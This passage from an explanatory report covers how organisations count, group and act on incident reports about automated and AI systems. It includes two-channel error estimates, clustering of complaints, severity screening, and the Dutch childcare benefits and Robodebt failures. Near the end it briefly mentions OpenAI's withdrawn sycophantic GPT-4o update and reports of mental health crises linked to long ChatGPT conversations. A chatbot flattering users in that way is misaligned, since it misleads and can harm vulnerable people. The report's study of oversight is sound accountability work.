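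In principle, the bank could estimate the two kinds of error separately. This would work well for the obvious errors, giving 35 × 25 / 17.5 = 50. For the hidden errors, each list has 5 and the expected overlap is 0.5, so in most months the lists would share none and the formula would divide by zero. Some errors can't appear on either list, such as those affecting people who never learn that software judged them, so the bank can't use the lists to estimate how many of these there are.

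A random re-review makes a much better second channel because complaints don't affect which cases are picked. The overlap also gives the reporting rate. If reviewers find 30 errors in the random sample and 12 of those customers had complained, about 40% of errors lead to a complaint. Physicians' comments on an AI scribe and their edits to its notes would be a poor pair of channels because the same person produces both.

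The estimate also depends on matching reports correctly. If customers give their names while staff record account numbers, the bank may overlook some cases that both groups reported. Missing 4 of the 12 would raise the estimate from 100 to 150.

### Grouping reports written in free text

The methods so far all start from counts, so somebody has to decide what to count. People report mistaken identity without using that term. They write that the app won't accept that they are who they say they are, or that it has opened an account for their sister.

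Software can sort such texts without being given a list of categories. Anthropic's Clio, for example, uses k-means clustering on a fixed batch of chat transcripts, according to Dai and colleagues. The software first turns each text into numbers. K-means then places a chosen number of centres among the texts, assigns each text to its nearest centre and moves each centre to the middle of its texts, repeating the last two steps until little changes. The language model Claude then names the resulting clusters.

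A language model can first restate each report as a short description of the alleged fault, which removes greetings, legal phrases and much of the padding in chatbot-written complaints. It can then propose categories from a sample of these descriptions. People edit the categories, and the model assigns every report to one or more of them, or to none. Dai and colleagues note that older text-analysis methods have also worked well on existing report databases. An administrator with simple reports may therefore not need a language model.

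Fluent labels can make the groups look more reliable than they are. The basic check is for a person to read random samples from inside and outside a group without seeing the model's answers. Suppose a hospital has 5,200 reports and the model puts 200 of them in a group called "wrong dose". A pharmacist reads 50 of the 200 and agrees with 45, so about 180 of the group belong there. She then reads 100 of the other 5,000 and finds two wrong doses, which suggests about 100 more among the 5,000 and brings the estimated total to 280. This estimate is uncertain, because finding two in a sample of 100 is compatible with anything from about a dozen to 350 missed reports.

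An administrator can also rerun the grouping with different settings to see which groups reappear, or take the majority answer from several runs, as the r/ChatGPT researchers did. She can add test reports about a known fault and see where the model puts them. She should check separately how it handles reports in other languages or with poor spelling, since a model that puts these in "other" will hide the problems of the people who wrote them.

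Changes in the tool that sorts reports can look like changes in the system. If the administrator switches to a newer language model in June and the "wrong dose" group doubles, she should have the new model sort May's reports as well before raising an alarm. When a company uses a model to sort complaints about that same model, the model may miss a wrong dose in a complaint just as it missed it in the note.

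### Rare but severe reports

Grouping finds what many people say but tends to lose what only one or two say. Suppose 400 people complain that a chatbot was cold or rude, and three report that it mocked them when they mentioned suicide. K-means assigns every text to a group, so the three will probably join the 400 under a label like "unfriendly tone". Methods that allow ungrouped texts can discard them as noise, as happened in the scribe study. The PRR criteria require at least three reports, so they would also exclude one or two, however serious.

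The remedy is to check reports for severity before looking for patterns. An administrator can have software screen each report for signs of death, serious injury, self-harm or danger to a child, and send anything suspicious straight to a person. She can accept many false alarms. If 5 of 10,000 reports are severe, a screen that wrongly flags 1% of the rest adds about 100 reports for her to read. Lowering the threshold until it wrongly flags 5% adds about 500, which is still a week's work at most, and makes the screen less likely to miss one of the five.

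Drug safety has a similar category called "designated medical events". These are rare, serious reactions often caused by drugs, such as torsade de pointes, a dangerous heart rhythm disturbance. Cutroneo and colleagues consider voluntary reports the best source of data on these events, since health records and clinical trials may miss them. An AI administrator could draw up a list of events for which a single credible report is enough to start an inquiry.

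### Choosing a method

The right method depends on what the overseer wants to know and on which figures she can get besides the reports.

| Question | Method | What it needs besides the reports |
|---|---|---|
| Which problems are people describing that nobody expected? | Grouping of free text | People to check the groups |
| Does one kind of problem stand out for this system? | Proportional reporting ratio | Reports about comparable systems or earlier versions |
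| Does the system harm one group more than others? | Sequential test | Each group's share of the reference population, and a defensible b |
| How many errors has nobody found? | Two-channel estimate | A second, independent list of confirmed errors |
| How often is the system wrong? | Re-review of a random sample | Access to the decisions and the evidence behind them |
| Has something very serious happened even once? | Severity screen, then a person | Somebody with the time and authority to follow it up |

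These methods can be used one after another, but the reports that suggest a pattern should not also be used to prove it. If the bank groups its first 200 complaints and notices that many mention several employers, those 200 will seem to confirm the pattern because the idea came from them. The bank should add a question about employers to the form, find out how common applicants with several employers are, and start the sequential test with complaint number 201.

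## What happens after a signal arrives

A statistical test can show that a bank's model probably harms applicants with several employers, but the model will keep rejecting them until someone with authority changes it. In two of the best-documented failures of automated government, many people had reported the problem years before anyone acted.

### From receipt to reply

Suppose a care worker writes to the bank to report that its model counted only one of her three jobs. A clerk records the date, gives her a reference number and tells her when to expect an answer. If the bank later claims that it knew nothing about the problem, she can use this record to prove that it received her report.

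The clerk then links her complaint to the record of the decision, including the model version, the inputs it used, the score and any override by a loan officer. The bank needs to save these records immediately. If it normally deletes inputs after 90 days and takes four months to open the complaint, nobody will be able to reconstruct the decision.

Next, someone sorts the report by severity (how bad the harm would be if the report were true) and credibility (how likely it is to be true). How well the report is written is a poor guide to either. A report can be credible without proof. If it concerns a bank's system, for example, it may be enough that the date and details match the bank's log.

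An investigator compares the care worker's payslips with the recorded income and confirms the error. She could correct this one file and close the complaint, but the bank has records of every application, so she can also look for other people with the same problem. Suppose she finds 600 refused applicants whose bank statements show more than one employer. She corrects their incomes and runs the model again, and it accepts 350 of them, so one complaint has uncovered 350 wrongful refusals. An outside body without those records might have needed hundreds of complaints to establish the pattern.

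Someone with authority over the model now has to decide what to do. The bank could send all applications of this kind to a loan officer, go back to an earlier version or suspend the model. If the bank decides to do nothing, it should write down why, so that the next investigator doesn't have to repeat the work.

Finally, the bank tells the care worker what it found and what it changed. It also has to write to the other 349, most of whom never complained. The follow-up options Dai and colleagues list for an AIR mechanism include a public notice about the problem and direct contact with the people who reported it.

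### When one report is enough

The lower the reporting rate, the more people are harmed while an organization waits for a second report. If 2.5% of the people harmed report it, as in the first loan example, about 40 more people will be harmed, on average, by the time the next report arrives. Waiting may be acceptable if a chatbot is using a clumsy phrase, but not if it is recommending a dangerous dose.

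An inquiry is worth opening when

p × H > C,

where p is the probability that the report points to a real fault, H is the harm that finding the fault now would prevent, and C is the cost of the inquiry. Suppose an inquiry costs $10,000 and a single report has a 5% chance of being right. If the fault could do $2 million of harm, the expected benefit is $100,000 and the operator should investigate. If it could do only $20,000 of harm, the expected benefit is $1,000 and the operator should wait. Forty similar reports might raise the probability to 60% and show that the fault is more widespread, with $50,000 of harm at stake. The expected benefit would then be $30,000, enough to justify an inquiry into a minor fault.

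The table shows how an operator might turn this into rules. The thresholds are invented, and a real operator would have to adjust them to its own systems and staff.

| Report | What triggers a response | First response |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot told someone to stop taking medication, and she is in hospital | One credible report | Save the conversation, have a person read it the same day, try to reproduce the answer |
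| An AI scribe wrote a wrong dose, and the physician corrected it | Three similar reports in a month, or one if the dose reached a patient | Check other notes for the same drug, warn physicians |
| A loan model recorded the wrong income | One report that payslips confirm | Search other refusals for the same error |
| One group files too many complaints about refusals | A flag from a sequential test | Re-review a random sample of that group's refusals and of everyone else's |
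| A chatbot's tone is irritating | The share of such reports doubles after an update | Consider a change in the next version |

Meeting the low threshold in the first row is enough to open an inquiry, but not to treat the suspicion as proved. The Dutch tax authority made that mistake with several hundred parents.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch state helps parents pay for childcare. Toeslagen ("Benefits"), a department of the Tax Administration, pays the money in advance and reclaims any excess later. It used a risk model to choose which applications its staff should check by hand. According to the parliamentary inquiry report *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"; Tweede Kamer, 2020), the model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications and used a few dozen indicators. The model was much simpler than today's chatbots. The Dutch data-protection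 authority found that the model's use of applicants' nationality was discriminatory from at least March 2016 to October 2018.

The case that eventually exposed the affair began with an anti-fraud team's suspicions about a childminding agency, not with the model. In July 2014 Toeslagen decided to end the benefits of all the roughly 232 families who used the agency. The Nationale ombudsman's *Geen powerplay maar fair play* (2017) describes the steps the law required. Toeslagen had to ask for documents, send a reminder if necessary, suspend payments only if it had a concrete suspicion, and end the benefit only once it had established that the family had no right to it. Instead, it ended the benefits first and asked for documents afterwards, although its earlier inspections had covered only 20 to 30 individual files. The computer system then rejected any new application that started on 1 September,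 the day the old benefit ended.

Toeslagen also followed an "all-or-nothing" rule, reclaiming the whole year's benefit if a parent had not paid her full share of the childcare costs or if a signature was missing. The table gives the main dates from the inquiry and the Ombudsman's report.

| Date | Signal or action |
|---|---|
| August 2013 | Officials tell the social affairs minister that reclaiming everything is a very harsh penalty for parents who did not know the rules |
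| Late 2014 | Officials tell the junior finance minister that the rule can cause parents serious financial problems |
| March 2017 | The highest administrative court condemns the way Toeslagen ended the benefits; a specialist in the department urges its managers to compensate parents |
| 9 August 2017 | The National Ombudsman publishes his report |
| June 2019 | The junior finance minister learns that officials had wrongly treated the 2014 parents as potential fraudsters |
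| Early November 2019 | He pauses forced debt collection in similar cases, after pressure from parliament |
| 25 December 2019 | The government ends the all-or-nothing rule |

The pause in debt collection therefore came about 27 months after the Ombudsman's report, and the end of the rule more than 28 months after it. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Tax Administration said that it had already stopped ending benefits during investigations in July 2016 (Belastingdienst, 2017). This helped future applicants but did not compensate the families from 2014.

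The specialist's memo reached the department's management team, but nobody told the junior minister, Eric Wiebes, about it. In September 2017 parliament was told in his name that there was no sign that parents had suffered unnecessary harm. He later told the inquiry that this answer was idiotic. Also in September 2017, officials wrote him a note on the legal consequences of apologising (Ministerie van Financiën's *Rapport Nationale ombudsman over gastouderopvang de juridische gevolgen van excuses aan burgers* (2017)). In April 2018 the Ombudsman was still asking about apologies and the number of objections and appeals (letter from the Belastingdienst, 2018).

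### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, automatically spread a person's annual income from tax records evenly over the year and compared the result with the income they had reported when claiming benefits. If the averaged income was higher, they could receive a demand for repayment.

Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims no benefits. For the other half she earns nothing and claims benefits correctly. Her annual income of A$13,000 averages A$500 over 26 fortnights, so she appears to have failed to report A$500 in every fortnight she claimed. The method was most misleading for people with irregular incomes, like the applicants in the loan example. Catherine Holmes, who led the official inquiry, called averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable" in a preface reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

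The Daily Aus' *Crude and cruel* (2023) puts the unlawful debts at over A$1.7 billion. The Robodebt scheme ended in 2020, after the Federal Court found it unlawful in late 2019. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* says ministers ignored or dismissed the concerns of victims, public servants, community organisations and lawyers for almost five years. That statement came from a government formed by the ministers' political opponents, but the inquiry's findings were also severe. Schneider's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says the inquiry found that the scheme was known to be inconsistent with social security law from the start.

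The report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) examines several checks that might have stopped the scheme but did not or could not, including government lawyers, an appeals tribunal and the Commonwealth Ombudsman. The first doubts came from lawyers at the Department of Social Services, who advised in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. The proposal that went to cabinet still said no change in the law was needed. In 2018 an outside law firm gave the department a draft opinion that averaging was unlawful, but the department never asked the firm to complete it.

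Staff warnings also reached the head of the department that ran the scheme. In early 2017 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer who worked on the debts, wrote to explain what was wrong with them. The department looked into her concerns and continued the scheme.

In 2017, tribunal member Terry Carney ruled in several cases that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The department did not appeal. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other people with similar debts could not easily learn of his reasoning. The Ombudsman also reported that year and recommended clearer letters and better help for recipients, but did not rule on whether the scheme was lawful.

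### Why the signals did not lead to action

In both the Netherlands and Australia, people who complained had to prove that the government was wrong. Letters from Toeslagen, the Dutch benefits agency, did not tell parents which documents were missing. An official at a public counter noted that one couple's papers looked correct. The families' lawyer said that many clients were refused even after handing in everything. Toeslagen said it had not asked for documents before ending the benefits because parents might have fabricated them. The Ombudsman rejected this reason, since people can forge documents at any stage. In Australia, people had to find payslips that were sometimes several years old.

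This burden of proof also distorts what an overseer can learn from complaints. When a parent fails to prove her case, her objection is recorded as rejected, which looks like evidence that the system was right. Senior Dutch tax officials assumed that about 80% of the parents in such groups were at fault, but the inquiry found no figures to support this. When Toeslagen reassessed the 2014 families, it found that about half were entitled to some or all of the money.

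The authorities also dealt with complaints one at a time. The families filed 390 objections to decisions that all came from the same operation, so the connection was clear without a statistical test. Menno Snel, who succeeded Wiebes in October 2017, nevertheless regarded the group as an isolated case whose problems officials had solved or were solving. The Ombudsman had already warned otherwise, citing an earlier investigation in which 3,745 families had waited three to six months for another benefit, and noting that the two cases had largely the same conclusion. By the time parliament debated the affair in its 2018–19 session, one member of the Tweede Kamer counted six sets of parliamentary questions and two ombudsman reports.

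Financial targets meant that errors could count as successes. Toeslagen received €25 million for extra checks on condition that it recovered the same amount every year by paying out less in unjustified benefits, and its directors worked to meet that target until 2019. A wrongly refused benefit would count towards the target unless somebody later subtracted it. The Australian government had similarly included savings from Robodebt in its budget. A company that rewards managers for the number of cases a model closes would give them the same reason not to fix a fault.

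Those who had doubts also lacked the authority to stop the system, or did not use it. In 2015 senior Dutch tax officials put the risk to innocent parents on a list of points to raise with politicians. The item stayed on the list for a long time and then disappeared, and the inquiry could not establish what had happened to it. In late 2014 Wiebes supported a proposal to reclaim only the unpaid part of a parent's contribution. The proposal needed the social affairs ministry's agreement, but officials there opposed it. Wiebes had offered to speak to the minister himself but forgot, and his staff did not remind him.

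Both cases became famous because they went badly wrong, so they can't show how often organisations with the same weaknesses still correct a fault in time. The Dutch courts share the blame because they upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019, which gave officials a reason to think they were right. In Australia, no reporting procedure would have been enough if, as Holmes concluded, officials used "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's illegality.

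### Who has the power to act

Toeslagen was a first-party administrator because it received objections to its own decisions. It could have restored the benefits within days. But the inquiry found that it did not handle objections independently of the first assessor, so parents were often appealing to the people who had already decided against them.

OpenAI has the same power over ChatGPT, and used it when it withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Dai and colleagues contrast that episode with Reddit threads from about the same time, in which people described severe mental health crises that seemed to result from long conversations with ChatGPT. They found no comparable public response to these threads. They suggest one reason is that likes and reposts on Twitter showed how many people had noticed the sycophancy, while each Reddit thread or magazine article described one person's experience.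 A simpler reason they give is that OpenAI could not fix these crises by restoring an older model. OpenAI did announce changes in October 2025 to the way ChatGPT responds to signs of psychosis or mania, so the two responses may have differed mainly in speed.

An organization that buys an AI system can restrict how its staff use it. A hospital whose AI scribe gets doses wrong could tell physicians to type the medication section themselves and use the scribe for everything else. This would protect its patients within a day, but other hospitals would still have the fault until the vendor fixed it. The hospital may also be slow to admit that a product it chose and paid for is unsafe.

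A third party has to persuade or compel someone else to act. The Ombudsman could investigate Toeslagen and publish his findings, but could only recommend a remedy. In 2019 he was still asking for a solution for the families he had written about in 2017, this time citing a new court ruling (Nextens).

Regulators can do more. Gailmard and colleagues point out that US agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration and the road-safety regulator already have recall and enforcement powers that cover some unsafe AI products. But they may not have enough staff. The US government's AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million in 2024, when Anthropic alone had secured $4 billion from Amazon. Enforcement can also fail because regulators don't take the initiative, as in New York City.

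These strengths suggest a division of work in which an outside body receives a copy of every serious report and the operator investigates. The operator would have to tell that body what it found, and a regulator could step in if the answer was late or implausible.

### Independent receipt, deadlines and boards

The best evidence for having an independent body receive reports is that aviation staff are willing to report to NASA, which cannot punish them. The evidence that independence leads to action is weaker. The Ombudsman identified faults that the tax authority had failed to correct, but he published his report 18 months after the lawyer's first complaint, and most of the remedy came more than two years after the report.

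Organisations can easily publish response times and then fail to meet them. Toeslagen had a legal deadline for deciding objections but missed it in 41% of cases, by an average of 18 months. It did not tell parents about the delays, and it took until mid-2017 to clear a backlog it had recognised in mid-2016.

A deadline would probably work better if the operator faced a consequence for missing it. For example, if a bank did not answer a complaint within eight weeks, the case could go automatically to an outside reviewer at the bank's expense. The automatic outside review in Medicare Advantage may already make insurers more careful, but nobody has tested this with an experiment.

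Board-level reporting has the least direct evidence behind it. *Leadership and Governance Indicators*, guidance from Shift, a nonprofit that works on business and human rights, recommends that boards regularly hear from people outside the company who are affected by its business, or from their legitimate representatives. A board would then get an unfiltered account, and people would be more willing to speak if they could see that their views had influenced a decision. Shift also suggests that boards ask for a root-cause analysis of any incident with a severe impact on human rights. It acknowledges that all this depends on people feeling able to raise concerns and on managers acting on what the board learns.

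The Dutch affair shows why hearing about a problem may not be enough. Lodewijk Asscher, the social affairs minister, received letters from parents who faced large repayments, and his officials warned him about the rule. But he never learned how many parents it affected, and nobody gave him a concrete proposal to change it. A useful report to a bank's board would therefore include the number of applicants a fault may have harmed, the options, who must choose between them, and the deadline.

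### Measuring whether a channel works

The most informative measure is probably the time from the first report of a fault to a change in the system. The measurement shouldn't end when the organisation closes the complaint, because it can do that without repairing anything. An average that covers only repaired faults is also misleading. If a company repaired three faults after 10, 20 and 30 days, while two others have been open for 300 and 500 days, its average repair time is 20 days, and repairing the other two would raise it. The company should therefore also publish the age of its open faults.

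The measured delay also depends on the starting date. For the Dutch all-or-nothing rule, it was 28 months from the Ombudsman's report but more than six years from the officials' warning of August 2013. An organisation that counts only from when it accepts that a report is serious can appear to respond quickly even if the report arrived years earlier.

Another measure is the share of known faults that the organisation first found through reports. If it confirmed 20 faults and found five of them this way, the share is 25%. This figure is hard to interpret without the totals, because an organisation that stopped testing its model could reach 100%. It is more useful alongside a check for earlier reports about the other 15 faults. If six of those had been reported, people had told the organisation about 11 of the 20 faults, but it had recognised only five from the reports. More publicity would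 do little for the other six, since those reports had already arrived.

An overseer can also send in test reports, as the auditors in New York did by phone, and count how many reach somebody who can act on them. She can ask a sample of people who reported a problem whether they received an answer that addressed it. Both checks take little effort and can reveal a broken reporting channel before a serious report gets lost.

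The number of reports is a poor substitute for any of these measures because it also depends on publicity and on whether people still expect an answer. It is also a bad target. A manager told to reduce complaints could hide the form, and one told to increase them could ask customers to report trivial problems, leaving investigators less time for serious ones.
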